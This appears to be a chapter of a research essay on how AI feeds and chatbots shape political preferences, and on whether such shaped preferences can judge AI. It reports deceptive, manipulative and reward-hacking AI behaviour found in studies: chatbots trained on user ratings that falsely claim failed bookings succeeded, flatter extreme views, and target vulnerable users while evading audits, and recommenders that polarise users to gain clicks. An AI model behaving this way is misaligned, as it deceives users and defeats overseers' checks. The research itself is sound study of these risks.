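These arguments point to three things that might discredit a preference: its content, its history, and the means that someone used to produce it.

Under a *content test*, a preference doesn't count if satisfying it would be bad for the person who holds it. Nussbaum relies on a test of this kind, and so does the first part of Khader's definition. But this test can't distinguish a fasting monk from a poor woman who eats just as little and has stopped asking for more, because both prefer a meagre diet and it harms them equally. To distinguish them, we have to look at their alternatives, since only the monk is free to eat more. Harmless preferences also pass a content test even when their origins are disreputable. Colburn (2011), in *Autonomy and adaptive preferences*, borrows an example from the philosopher Roger Crisp, in which a cinema flashes single-frame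 advertisements for ice cream during a film. By the interval the audience wants ice cream, which will do them no harm.

Whether a preference passes a *history test* depends on how it formed. In "Autonomy and Personal History" (1991), the philosopher John Christman proposed that a desire is a person's own if she would not have resisted the process that formed it, had she paid attention to that process. Her reflection must also be minimally rational and free of self-deception, and her ability to reflect must not have been disabled. The piano teacher passes this test, but most of the cinema audience would fail it.

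The hard case for this test comes from Marilyn Friedman, and Colburn uses it against a related theory. A woman's upbringing has taught her to obey her husband. She does not want to wash the dishes, but she wants to be rid of that reluctance. This second want is a *second-order preference*, a preference about which preferences to have. If she looks back on her upbringing, she may well approve of it. Yet the reluctance seems more her own than the approval does. Christman's conditions on reflection help only if we can show that her upbringing damaged her ability to reflect. If our only evidence is that she values obedience, we are again judging her preferences by their content.

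A *means test* checks whether someone shaped the preference by bypassing the person's judgment. Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum (2019), writing about online manipulation, define *manipulation* as intentionally and covertly influencing people's decisions by exploiting weaknesses in how they decide. Rational persuasion, by contrast, works openly. Thomas Mitchell and Thomas Douglas (2024) say it occurs when the persuader offers only reasons, the other person changes her mind because she recognises some of them, and the persuader intends all this.

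The cinema fails the means test, but its viewers' preference for ice cream is harder to judge. Suppose the manager confesses, and some viewers decide they want ice cream anyway because the evening is hot. Colburn observes that their preference now has a different explanation, so it is no longer covert. The manager has still done something wrong. The means test is therefore more useful for judging influencers than for judging the preferences they create. This is not a serious drawback when the aim is to judge an AI system.

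A test of the means used to shape a preference has a more serious problem if it checks only for a manipulator. It would miss the fox, the example that started the discussion, because nobody manipulated him. Elster insists that adaptation comes from the person who adapts. Rulers benefit when their subjects are content with little, but the subjects adapt because constant frustration is hard to bear.

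Colburn tries to cover both cases with the idea of a *covert* influence, one that could explain a preference only if it stayed hidden from the person who has it. The fox cannot go on sincerely calling the grapes sour once he realises that he does so because they are out of reach. Colburn complains that Elster cannot explain what makes the bad mechanisms bad, because he never defines autonomy and treats it as whatever remains once they are gone. Colburn also denies that the problem is that adaptation is unconscious, since hunger and sleepiness arise unconsciously too. Hunger is not covert, because people can still feel hungry when they know why they do.

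### A voter who never sees an option

Suppose Dana lives in a town with high water bills and gets most of her political information from an AI assistant and a personalised feed. Whenever she asks what the town could do, the assistant suggests a price cap, help for poor households or a stricter regulator. It never mentions that the town could buy the water company. Two years later a pollster asks Dana about public ownership, and she says she doesn't want it.

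She might have got there in several ways. Perhaps she had never heard of the idea and politely told the pollster no, so she had no earlier want to adapt. Perhaps a neighbour once mentioned it and she liked it, but she never saw it again among the realistic options and, like the fox, lost interest. Persuasion would be involved only if we changed the case so that the assistant told her public ownership would raise her bills and she believed it.

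An auditor can check persuasion by reading what the assistant wrote about public ownership. If the assistant left that option out, the auditor has nothing on it to read, and every answer Dana received may have been true and useful. The auditor would have to compare those answers with the ones the assistant could have given, and somebody would have to decide which options to include in the comparison. Persuasion also leaves Dana with a reason she can give her neighbour, who can then dispute it, but if she has merely lost interest, the neighbour has no argument to answer.

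Elster's point about reversibility suggests an experiment. The operator could put public ownership back on the menu for some months and then remove it. If Dana had simply never heard of it, she would learn about it and keep her new opinion after it was removed. If she had adapted, her interest would rise when the option was listed and fall when it was removed. If the assistant had persuaded her that bills would go up, seeing the option listed would not be enough to change her mind. Real voters also forget things and hear other news, but comparing groups of users could still reveal the pattern.

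The content test doesn't help much here. To decide whether Dana's indifference is bad for her, an examiner would first have to decide whether public ownership is a good policy, which the voters are supposed to settle. On contested policies like this one, the test would replace the democratic will with the examiner's opinion. It works better when the missing item is something nearly everyone needs, such as information on how to register to vote.

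The history test does better. Someone could tell Dana why the assistant left the option out and ask whether she minds. If the law forbids the purchase, she will probably think leaving it out was sensible. She will probably object if the water company paid for the omission, and she may also object if the software dropped the option because few users clicked on it. No assistant can list everything, so she cannot reasonably demand a complete list, but she can judge the rule for what gets left out. The test still has the weakness that Friedman's example exposed, because after two years Dana may trust the assistant so completely that she accepts any rule it follows.

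The result of the means test depends on intention. If an operator hides the option so that voters will forget about it, that looks like manipulation, because the influence is covert and exploits the fact that people rarely miss what they never see. If the option disappeared because of a ranking rule that nobody designed for that purpose, it is not manipulation under Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum's definition. Dana's poll answer is equally poor evidence of what she wants in both cases. The means test can therefore help a regulator assign blame, but the history test is the better guide to how much weight to give her answer.

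### Is it undemocratic to discount what people say they want?

An obvious objection is that Dana is an adult who has given an answer, and a stranger proposes to ignore it for her own good. Any party that loses an election could say that the winners' voters had adapted their preferences or been misled. And since these theories grew out of cases of poverty and oppression, officials may use them to justify discounting the people they already listen to least. A standard meant to be democratic would then depend on an expert's opinion of which citizens think properly.

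Nussbaum replies that a government should guarantee capabilities, such as being able to eat, vote or leave home safely, and let people choose whether to use them. For Dana, this would mean showing her the missing option and leaving her free to reject it. That answers the charge of coercion, but someone still has to choose which capabilities to guarantee. Nussbaum calls her list tentative and revisable. Even so, in a 2001 article also called *Adaptive preferences and women's options*, she accepts that the list includes things many people have preferred not to grant women, and argues that some existing preferences are a bad basis for policy. This will not reassure people who think a majority should have the last word.

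Khader's approach gives the expert less power. If a preference looks adaptive, she would have outsiders start a conversation with the woman who holds it, who then decides whether to revise or keep it. This is respectful but slow. A development worker can do it in a village, but a regulator would have to sample a few hundred users, who may not resemble the rest.

For a test of AI systems, the most useful reply is to treat Dana like the pupils who grew up on one publisher's novels. Her preference still counts, but it is poor evidence about whoever shaped it. The town can count her vote like anybody else's. A regulator can also, without overruling her, decline to treat her indifference to public ownership as proof that the assistant serves her well, because the assistant's own omissions may have produced that indifference.

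This separation is harder to maintain in practice. If developers retrain their systems to satisfy the preferences that regulators accept as evidence, whoever decides which preferences to accept will influence what millions of people see. That is a good reason to prefer tests that citizens can answer for themselves, to put the history question to actual users instead of guessing their answers, and to ask everyone. Comfortable people adapt too, and often come to see their advantages as normal, so a regulator who questions only the contentment of the poor is applying the test unfairly.

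## How much do AI systems change what citizens think and want?

With AI systems, researchers can run experiments to measure the kind of influence that Lippmann, Galbraith and Lindblom could only argue about. They randomly assign some people to use a system and others to go without it, then ask both groups the same questions. Because the assignment is random, a difference between the groups that is too large to be luck must be the system's effect.

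Studies report their results in points, which can refer to several different scales, none of which converts directly into votes. Some compare the share of people who agree with a statement, so if 25% of one group agrees and 20% of the other does, the effect is five percentage points. Most chatbot experiments instead ask each person to rate their agreement from 0 to 100, and report the change in the average rating. A ten-point effect could then mean that everybody moved from 45 to 55, or that one person in ten went from 0 to 100 while nobody else moved. Studies of hostility between parties use a "feeling thermometer", on which people rate their warmth towards the other side from 0 to 100 degrees.

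### Feeds that choose what people see

During the 2020 American presidential campaign, Meta worked with academics on experiments with Facebook and Instagram users. For some users, the researchers replaced the algorithmic feed with a chronological one, which shows the newest posts first. Those users saw a substantially different mix of political content and used the platforms less, but neither their political attitudes nor their polarization detectably changed. Related experiments on posts from like-minded sources and on reshared posts also found no effect on attitudes. These results, published in 2023, are still good evidence against the idea that a feed can transform its users' politics in a few months.

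But Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, point out that turning an algorithm off tests only what happens when it stops. If the algorithm changed people's views soon after they started using it, and the change lasted, turning it off later would have no effect, however large the original change. To test for this, researchers had to turn an algorithm on for people who had not been using it.

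The experiment was possible because X, in the summer of 2023, let users choose between a chronological feed and an algorithmic one. About 76% of the American users in the study started on the algorithmic feed, the default, and 24% on the chronological one. The researchers randomly assigned everyone to one feed or the other and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks. Of the 4,965 people who completed the final survey, some had switched the algorithm on, some had switched it off, and the rest had kept their original feed and served as the comparison.

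Switching on the algorithmic feed moved people's opinions in a conservative direction. Compared with those who stayed on the chronological feed, users who switched were 5.5 percentage points more likely to call the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable (about 25% against 20%). They were 7.4 points less likely to have a positive view of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, and 4.7 points more likely to prioritize issues Republicans care about, such as immigration and crime. An index combining all the questions on policy and current events moved by 0.12 standard deviations. If opinions follow a bell curve, a shift of that size would take someone from the 50th percentile to roughly the 55th.

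The direction of the shift fits what the algorithm promoted. It showed conservative posts about 20% more often than the chronological feed did, and posts from news organisations 58% less often. The shift seems to have come mainly from Republicans and independents, with Democrats barely moving, but the sample was too small to be sure. Party loyalty and hostility towards the other party did not change detectably.

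### Did switching the algorithm off undo the effect?

Among the 3,759 users who began on the algorithmic feed, those who switched it off ended up with much the same opinions as those who kept it. The differences on the same three questions were one percentage point or less, and chance could explain all of them. This matches the Meta result, and the algorithm's influence seems to persist after users switch it off.

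However, nobody in the study switched the algorithm on and then off again. The people who switched it off had been using it before the study began, so Gauthier and colleagues had to infer persistence by comparing different people. Users who choose the chronological feed are older and better educated than the rest, and they read more news on X. The researchers reweighted the two groups to match on such measured traits, and the contrast remained. But people who seek out the chronological setting may also like to be in control, and may react differently to a change of feed, which no survey question in the study would have detected.

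The best evidence that the effect persists is in the accounts people followed. Users who switched the algorithm on started following more conservative political activists. If these users were shown a chronological feed, the share of posts from conservative accounts would be 9 percentage points higher than in the comparison group. So a user who turns the algorithm off keeps following and reading the accounts it led her to. The exact size of the difference is uncertain because the data on feed contents come from the minority of users who agreed to install a browser extension, but the mechanism is simple and plausible.

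It would also explain why quitting a platform has had political effects when changing the feed has not, since people who quit lose the accounts they follow as well as the algorithm. People who left Facebook for an experiment in 2018 became less polarized. In another experiment, during the 2020 election, leaving Facebook reduced reported votes for Trump on balance, though this result missed the significance threshold the researchers had set in advance.

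If that reading is right, an auditor who switches off a feed algorithm and sees no change cannot conclude that it is harmless. About three-quarters of the X users in the study were already on the algorithmic feed, so an opinion poll of X users would have reflected any effect the algorithm had on them.

### Hostile posts and warmer feelings

X's algorithm did not affect hostility between parties in that study, but a more targeted change to the feed did in another. In *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2025) built a browser extension that rearranged each participant's feed as it loaded, which they did without X's cooperation. They tested it during the 2024 campaign on 1,256 Americans who identified with one of the two main parties. A language model scored political posts for eight attitudes, including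 hatred of the other party and support for undemocratic practices, and flagged any post that expressed at least four of them.

The study lasted ten days, including a three-day baseline. For the next week, the researchers pushed the flagged posts far down some participants' feeds, which cut their exposure by 91%. In a parallel experiment, other participants saw about 23% more of these posts. Piccardi and colleagues' 2024 preprint reports, from a survey the day after, that seeing fewer hostile posts made people 2.11 degrees warmer towards the other party, and seeing more made them 2.48 degrees colder. Both estimates are imprecise, and the first could be anywhere from 0.15 to 4.06 degrees.

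The researchers compare each effect to about three years' worth of change in American partisan feeling. Participants moved only two degrees on a hundred-degree scale in a week, which equals three years of change mostly because such feelings shift slowly across a country. About three-quarters of participants said afterwards that they had noticed no effect on their experience of X. This suggests that they were probably not giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted, and that most people would not know such an influence was there to object to.

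Nobody checked whether the warmth lasted beyond that next day, and other research gives some reason to doubt that it did. *Why Depolarization is Hard* (2025) combined 77 attempts to reduce partisan animosity and found an average improvement of 5.4 points on a 101-point scale, which faded within two weeks. But most of those attempts were temporary, whereas a platform that adopted a new ranking rule would apply it every day, so the fading may not apply to people who keep using the app.

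### Chatbots that argue

Unlike a feed, which can only select from what other people have posted, a chatbot can argue with its user and answer her objections. The largest study of chatbot persuasion, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), involved 76,977 adults in the United Kingdom, 19 language models and 707 political issues. Each participant rated their agreement with a political statement twice. Between the two ratings, those in the treatment group talked to a model that had secret instructions to win them over to a given position.

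The conversations lasted nine minutes on average and moved people 9.4 points on the 0–100 scale. For the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions, the researchers estimate an effect of 15.9 points, and 26.5 among people who initially disagreed with the position. Conversation itself added to the effect, which was about ten points for a discussion and about seven when participants only read a 200-word message written by the same model.

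These were mostly policy questions on which many participants may not have had strong views. People tend to be surer about whom they want to win an election, so Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025), in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, had models argue for one of the two leading candidates in the 2024 American presidential election and the 2025 Canadian and Polish elections. The conversations shifted preferences between the candidates by more than Lin and colleagues say is typical of video adverts. Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* reports that a chatbot arguing for Trump moved Kamala Harris's voters towards him, and one arguing for Harris moved Trump's voters towards her. David Rand, a senior author of both studies, told Scientific American that the findings go against the usual belief that changing people's minds about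 politics is extremely hard.

Nature Asia (2025) notes that the election experiments were artificial in that participants knew the AI would try to persuade them. It is unclear whether this made the AI more or less persuasive. The warning might have made people defensive, in which case an undeclared persuader would do better, or it might have made them pay closer attention than they would at home.

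### Better than the best human persuaders

A nine-point effect would matter less if any competent person could achieve it. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared chatbots with increasingly skilled human persuaders in live text conversations about ten UK policies. The people being persuaded did not know whether they were talking to a human or a machine. The comparison group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

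Ordinary members of the public, paid an hourly wage and a small bonus, shifted their conversation partners' views by 4.7 points. The winners of a three-week persuasion tournament shifted views by 7.2 points, and professional canvassers, with a median of about 10,000 such conversations in their careers, by 6.9. The most persuasive group was 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, who shifted views by 8.3 points. They chose the issues they expected to argue best, had three weeks' notice and about eight hours of paid research, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The AI shifted views by 4.6 points more than the debaters did.

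The researchers then let 43 of the debaters practise against the AI that had beaten them. The debaters could look up what the AI would have said in their place at any point in their old conversations. After two four-hour sessions they reached 9.7 points, an improvement that chance could explain, and the AI still led by 4.1 points. None of the 275 people tested in the contests with the public and the debaters beat the AI's average.

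Among people who initially opposed a policy, 48% supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24% to 34% for human persuaders, depending on the kind of persuader. These percentages are easier to picture than shifts on a scale, and they are closer to what a vote would count. But some people would have changed sides after any conversation, or just from being asked twice, so the gap between AI and humans is more informative than the 48%.

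In the last experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking either to an AI or to a canvasser from a firm that had raised funds for the charity for seven years. The AI increased donations by 21.3 pence per person and the canvassers by 6.6 pence. Measuring donations makes it harder to argue that people were just being polite on a questionnaire, although giving away a pound received from a researcher is much easier than changing one's vote.

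### Why volume persuades, and what it does to accuracy

The debaters took a minute and a half to write a message of about 54 words, while the AI wrote 294 words almost at once. When the researchers forced the AI to write as little and as slowly as a debater, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. The restricted AI made about 12 checkable factual claims per conversation, compared with about 37 when it was unrestricted. Across all the groups, human and AI, the number of claims predicted persuasion, accounting for 89% of the differences in persuasion between the groups.

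The 2025 study by Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues had found the same pattern in AI models. The researchers gave models eight different instructions, including telling stories, appealing to the other person's moral values, and asking sympathetic questions. Telling the model to supply facts and evidence worked best. Giving models information about the person they were talking to added only about 0.4 points. This is somewhat reassuring for anyone who worries that a chatbot will sway the farmer and the shopkeeper by giving them different reasons, since most of the effect would remain if both heard the same ones. But a chatbot already tailors the conversation to some extent by replying to what the farmer says, and the experiment measured only how much personal information adds to that.

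Training a model to persuade had a larger effect than tailoring its messages to each person. When the researchers used a second model to pick whichever of a dozen draft replies looked most likely to change the person's mind, a small open-source model that could run on a laptop became about as persuasive as one of OpenAI's leading models of the time. A regulator that watched only the largest companies would therefore miss some capable persuaders.

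Persuasion by facts would be good news if the facts were true, and about 81% of the models' claims passed the accuracy check. But the settings that made models more persuasive tended to make them less accurate. When a version of GPT-4o was told to supply information, its share of accurate claims fell from 78% to 62%. In the most persuasive settings, nearly 30% of claims were inaccurate.

The falsehoods do not seem to be what persuades people. One model was no more persuasive when told to invent information. "It's not like lies are more compelling than truth," Rand told Science News. The falsehoods probably appear because a model trying to make a great many claims runs out of good ones. But listeners did not penalise false claims in the experiments of Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues. The share of a persuader's claims that were false had almost no relation to whether people thought the persuader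 had lied, and people felt just as well informed by false claims as by true ones.

False claims may also favour one side more than the other. In a commentary quoted by Nature Asia, Chiara Vargiu and Alessandro Nai warn that models can spread inaccuracies unevenly even when told to be truthful, because of imbalances in what they "know". Two campaigns could then give the same chatbot the same instructions to be truthful and mislead voters by different amounts.

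### Assistants with no instructions to persuade

In all these chatbot experiments, the researchers told the model which side to take. Most people who ask an assistant about politics use one without such instructions. The experiments therefore measure how much chatbots can sway people when an operator wants them to, which may be far more than they do in ordinary use.

Ordinary use of AI can also shift people's views. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues report that hundreds of millions of people talk to general-purpose chatbots every week, sometimes about politics, and cite research in which such conversations changed people's political views even though the chatbots had not been told to persuade. Tomašev and colleagues cite a trial in which an opinionated writing assistant shifted people's views. Someone using a writing assistant is only trying to write something and may never think of it as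 a political conversation, so she has less reason to argue back.

Deliberate persuasion by AI now also happens outside the laboratory. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues cite reports that campaigns and covert influence operators are using chatbots to exchange texts with voters. Text is a natural place to start because American campaigns already send billions of messages each election cycle.

### How long persuasion lasts

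Most of the effect of a conversation wears off. In the 2025 study, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues found that 36% to 42% of it remained a month after people talked to GPT-4o. In Lin and colleagues' election experiments, about a third remained after more than a month.

The longest follow-up comes from the contest with human experts. In September 2026, about ten months after most of the conversations, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues had 2,782 of the participants rate the same policies again. In this group, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points straight after the conversation to 1.9 points, about 14% of the original. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was not distinguishable from zero. In the charity experiment, people who received a new £1 bonus four and a half months later did not give a detectably larger share of it if they had talked to the AI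 or a canvasser.

The persuasive effect of a single conversation with AI is mostly temporary, but it does not fade at a constant rate. If 60% of the effect vanished every month, about 0.01% of it would be left after ten months, too little for any survey to detect. So the loss must be fast at first and then slow down, leaving a small remainder that lasts. The figures come from different models and issues, and the true remainder could be anywhere from 0.4 to 3.3 points, so it may be tiny. Still, it suggests that some people were persuaded and were not just being agreeable at the time.

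Feeds may have longer-lasting effects than chatbots because they can change whom people follow. The X users who followed a new activist got more posts from that activist every day, whereas a chatbot user has only what she remembers once the conversation ends. A system that changes where people will get their information next year may therefore matter more than one that persuades them in a single conversation, even if its effect looks smaller in an experiment.

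### The sceptics' case

Sceptics have good reason to think mass persuasion is weak. One large analysis, which Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues cite, covered 59 randomised experiments on political adverts and found small effects regardless of context, message, sender or receiver. Most people already have opinions, and most are not paying attention. AI does not remove either obstacle. A few years ago, AI messages were on average no more persuasive than human ones, and a purpose-built debating machine could not match professional debaters.

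The newest results refute the claim that machines argue badly, but they don't answer the sceptics' main point, which is about how many people would hear the arguments. The participants agreed to take part, were paid, and spent a median of 14 minutes on a political discussion that most people would never start. Both groups of researchers concede that the long, fact-heavy conversations that persuade best may be the hardest to get people into outside a survey. Messages usually differ much more in how many people they reach than in how persuasive they are, so reach usually matters more to their overall effect.

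If a campaign got one voter in twenty to talk to its chatbot once, with the average effect from the 2025 study, opinion across the whole electorate would move by 9.4 × 0.05, or about half a point. At the rate of fading measured for GPT-4o, about 0.2 points would be left a month later. Even that might disappear if the opposing campaign did the same thing equally well. We can't tell from the experiments, because almost all of them had a single persuader who faced no opponent. In a real campaign, a voter who has just heard 37 claims for a policy may soon hear several against it.

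The same arithmetic can also be used against the sceptics. Suppose half of all voters ask an ordinary assistant about an issue, the assistant leans slightly to one side, and the conversation is only a tenth as persuasive as those in the study. Opinion again moves by about half a point, without anyone running a campaign, spending money or trying to persuade. Rival campaigns would not cancel this out if the popular assistants leaned the same way. People also return to their assistants, so whatever remains of one conversation's effect after it fades could add to the effect of the next. Whether effects build up this way is unknown, and it is probably the most important thing to find out.

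Other possible limits on AI persuasion look weak. Labelling messages as AI-generated has not been found to make them less persuasive. Political knowledge does not offer much protection either, since the AI's lead over human persuaders was 7.0 points among less informed people and still 5.4 among better informed ones. In the 2025 study, participants could stop after two exchanges and still be paid, but they stayed for seven on average. However, they had already signed up for a survey, and people who come across AI messages in daily life may leave sooner.

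The sceptics are probably right that one AI conversation, or one week with a different feed, will not transform a country's politics. Their evidence is much less informative about systems that people use every day for years. In the study of X, the closest thing to a test of daily use, seven weeks of ordinary scrolling changed some answers by five to seven percentage points. But the study covered only active users of one platform during one summer, and the platform's owner could have changed the algorithm halfway through without telling the researchers.

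### Beliefs or values?

Someone who supports a policy after hearing 37 factual claims may still want what she wanted before and have changed only her opinion about how to get it. In Kanwal and Tran's terms, her belief state has changed but her preference state has not. The chatbot experiments cannot separate the two kinds of change because they record only how strongly people agree with a policy. Since facts and evidence worked better than appeals to moral values, most of the change was probably in beliefs. A researcher could check by correcting the false claims afterwards. If agreement then fell, it had depended on those claims.

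This would make much of the influence less worrying, since people can correct beliefs, and a citizen who has learned something true is better able to say what she wants. Some worry would remain, because the participants could not tell the true claims from the false ones, and ten months later they will hardly remember which claims they heard, let alone check them.

The feed experiments come a little closer to showing a change in values. Switching on X's algorithm changed which problems people thought most important, but not which party they identified with. The change in priorities could still come from a change in beliefs, because someone who sees more posts about crime may conclude that there is more crime. Feelings towards the other party are harder to explain as beliefs, and they moved by only about two degrees. On the present evidence, AI systems can fairly easily change people's opinions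 on particular questions, which are mostly what polls and referendums measure, but they change people's loyalties much less easily.

### The effects side by side

The figures in the table use different scales, so a larger number in one row does not necessarily mean a stronger influence.

| Experiment | What the points measure | Effect at the end | Effect later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook and Instagram, algorithm off (2020) | Political attitudes and polarization | None detected | Not applicable |
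| Gauthier and colleagues, X's algorithm on for 7 weeks | Percentage points of users | 4.7 (Republican priorities), 5.5 (Trump investigations), 7.4 (Zelensky) | Not measured |
| Gauthier and colleagues, X's algorithm off for 7 weeks | Percentage points of users | 1 or less on the same questions, none detectable | Not measured |
| Piccardi and colleagues, fewer hostile posts for a week | Degrees of warmth towards the other party | +2.1 | Not measured |
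| Piccardi and colleagues, more hostile posts for a week | Degrees of warmth towards the other party | −2.5 | Not measured |
| Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, one AI conversation | Points of agreement, 0–100 | 9.4 on average, 15.9 at most | 36–42% left after a month (GPT-4o) |
| Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, one AI conversation | Points of agreement, 0–100 | 12.9 | 1.9 after 5–10 months |
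| Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, one conversation with a human persuader | Points of agreement, 0–100 | 7.3 | 0.4 after 5–10 months, not detectable |
| Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, one AI conversation about a charity | Percentage points of a £1 bonus donated | 21.3 | None detected after 4.5 months |

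## Why would AI systems, or those who run them, shape the will they answer to?

Experiments can measure how far AI systems move opinion, but they don't explain why the movement would favour the systems or their owners. If millions of small influences pointed in every direction, most would cancel out and hardly change a national poll. The circularity of judging AI by opinions it has shaped matters most when something selects for influences that make the public's verdict more favourable. Training can select for them without anybody intending it, as can people who deliberately use AI to win the public support they need.

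### Training a feed to change its audience

In *reinforcement learning*, software tries different actions, receives a numerical reward for each, and comes to favour those that bring the most reward over time. For a news feed, the reward is usually a click or a like. An ordinary recommender predicts what a user will click on next, whereas one trained by reinforcement learning can also choose an item less likely to be clicked now if it leads to more clicks later. Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, report that Facebook and other large platforms had begun to adopt such systems.

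A feed can get more clicks over time by learning what a user likes or by changing what she likes. Kasirzadeh and Evans call it *user tampering* when a system manipulates users' opinions as part of a strategy to maximise long-term engagement. They test for it by imagining a world in which recommendations never affect anyone's preferences. If training in that world would have produced different recommendations, the real system is exploiting its influence on preferences.

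To see whether a standard algorithm would do this, Kasirzadeh and Evans simulated a feed that offers a user 30 political articles, one at a time, from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. Each simulated user has a probability of clicking on each kind of article. The "strong left" user starts at 40% for left-wing articles and 10% for the others. Drawing on research about social media, they also made users grow more attached to their own side whenever the feed showed them the opposing one. They gave the algorithm no information about this effect.

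Suppose that eight right-wing articles raise the strong-left user's click rate on left-wing articles to 75%, the highest that the simulation allows. A feed that showed her only left-wing articles could expect 30 × 0.4 = 12 clicks. A feed that first annoyed her with the eight right-wing articles could expect only 0.8 clicks from those, but 16.5 from the 22 left-wing articles that follow, for a total of 17.3.

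The algorithm found a strategy like this. With left-wing users, it spent roughly the first quarter of the sequence testing their reactions to left-wing and centrist articles. In the second quarter, it mostly recommended right-wing articles, which they rarely clicked on. In the second half, it went back to left-wing articles, which they now liked more. It did the same with right-wing users, with left and right swapped. With the centrist, whose preferences it could not change, it recommended what he already liked.

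Kasirzadeh and Evans built the polarising effect into their simulation, so their result is evidence that a standard algorithm can find and use such an effect if one exists, not that real users react this way. They also tried a crude rule that recommends at random for the first third of the sequence and then sticks with whichever source has done best, and it earned about as many clicks. They think this makes matters worse, because training kept arriving at the manipulative strategy although a mostly harmless one was nearly as good. But it also suggests that a platform could forbid the manipulative strategy without losing many clicks, at least in this simplified simulation.

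### Preferences that are easier to satisfy

In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) simulated users who adapt in a way that resembles Elster's account. These users form expectations about what the feed will offer and shift towards preferences it can satisfy, while keeping some of their existing preferences.

In one simulation, each user's taste is a point on a circle, and the researchers made users more predictable around two points. Predictable users give a recommender more engagement because fewer of its suggestions miss. A recommender that learned to maximise engagement over the whole run moved users far from their original tastes and clustered them in one place. Another that learned to maximise engagement at each step moved them in the same direction, but less, so a system can shift people's tastes without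 planning ahead.

Because the users were simulated, the researchers knew their preferences at every moment. They could score the same recommendations against users' current preferences, their initial preferences, and the preferences they would have developed if the feed had chosen items at random.

| Recommender | Score by current preferences | Score by starting preferences | Score by preferences under a random feed |
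|---|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Far-sighted | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Far-sighted, with a penalty for shifting tastes | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

Any benchmark that used current preferences would rank the ordinary far-sighted recommender first, even though its recommendations had slightly negative value by the tastes users started with. The recommender changed users' preferences, as the converting system did in the example of the hundred citizens, but nobody designed it to.

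For the last row, the researchers rewarded the recommender equally for all three scores. As expected, it did better on the measures added to its reward, but its ordinary engagement score fell by about 30%. Carroll and colleagues call this drop slight, though a company that sells advertising might disagree.

They had also chosen a setting in which a far-sighted system would gain by shifting tastes, and they accepted that many real settings may differ. They noted in 2022 that nobody had yet measured how much undesirable influence of this kind recommenders have in practice.

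### Chatbots trained on a thumbs-up

A chatbot can please its users in more ways than a feed can, because it writes its own content. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained small chatbots, mainly one of Meta's Llama models, on ratings from simulated users. In each round, the chatbot held thousands of conversations with another language model, which played the users and gave a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. The researchers then trained the chatbot towards the replies users liked and away from those they disliked before the next round.

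The chatbot had already been through ordinary safety training and mostly behaved well at first, but its behavior worsened within a few rounds of further training. When a booking tool failed, the chatbot told users their trip was booked, because users who heard about the error tended to give it a thumbs-down. When users asked about politics, it guessed their opinion from the question and agreed strongly, however extreme the opinion was. It was already quite agreeable on politics before the further training, which made it more so.

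Few real people would reward a chatbot for encouraging them to take drugs. So in one experiment, Williams and colleagues made only 2% of the users "gameable", meaning they gave high ratings to harmful encouragement. The chatbot learned to recognise these users from cues in their background and encouraged only them, while giving everyone else sensible advice. Its average rating would have looked excellent, and an auditor who read 50 random conversations would have had a 36% chance of missing the gameable users. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language found no difference between this chatbot and the original.

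The researchers also tried to prevent the damage by mixing ordinary safety examples into the training data, up to three-quarters of the total. This did little to reduce the harm but improved the chatbot's scores on safety tests. Using another model to remove harmful conversations before training often worked better. In the booking experiment, this stopped the chatbot from lying about bookings. But the chatbot then started talking users out of their trips, which is harder to catch. For instance, it asked if they were sure about New York in this weather.

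All the users were simulated, and someone could object that the researchers had instructed them to give foolish ratings. Williams and colleagues answer that a small minority of such users is enough to produce the behavior, and the 2% experiment supports this. It doesn't show how often commercial chatbots, which developers train on many other signals, learn the same behavior.

### Flattery in real use

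*Sycophancy* is a chatbot's tendency to flatter its users or agree with them more than they deserve. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reports that 11 leading models, when asked for personal advice, endorsed users' actions 50% more than humans did. Some of the requests came from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask if they were in the wrong. The researchers picked 2,000 posts whose writers the forum had judged to be at fault, and on average the models said the writer was not at fault in 51% of them. Strangers on a forum may be harsher than friends, so some of the gap could be ordinary politeness.

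Cheng and colleagues then asked 800 people to discuss a real quarrel they had had with a chatbot for eight rounds. Half of the setups used a chatbot that flattered about as much as commercial models do, and the rest used one that didn't. On seven-point scales, people who talked to the flattering chatbot rated themselves about one point more in the right and about half a point less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated its answers 9% higher, trusted it more, and were more willing to use it again. Since the researchers compared the two chatbots with each other, part of the difference may come from the other chatbot talking people out of their position.

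Flattery may not affect political opinions the way it affects quarrels with friends. If it does, a 60–40 split would stay at 60–40, but both sides would become surer of themselves and rate the assistant highly for flattering them. A poll that counted only how many people were on each side would show no change.

In Sharma and colleagues' study of Claude, users tended to approve of conversations that could distort their judgment, but less so when they noticed the harm. Conversations got a thumbs-up more often than average when users had visibly adopted a false belief, for example when they thanked Claude for opening their eyes to a conspiracy. They got a thumbs-up much less often when users regretted sending a message that Claude had written for them, saying things like "it wasn't me". Ratings are therefore a fair guide to harms that users recognise, but they reward some harms that users don't.

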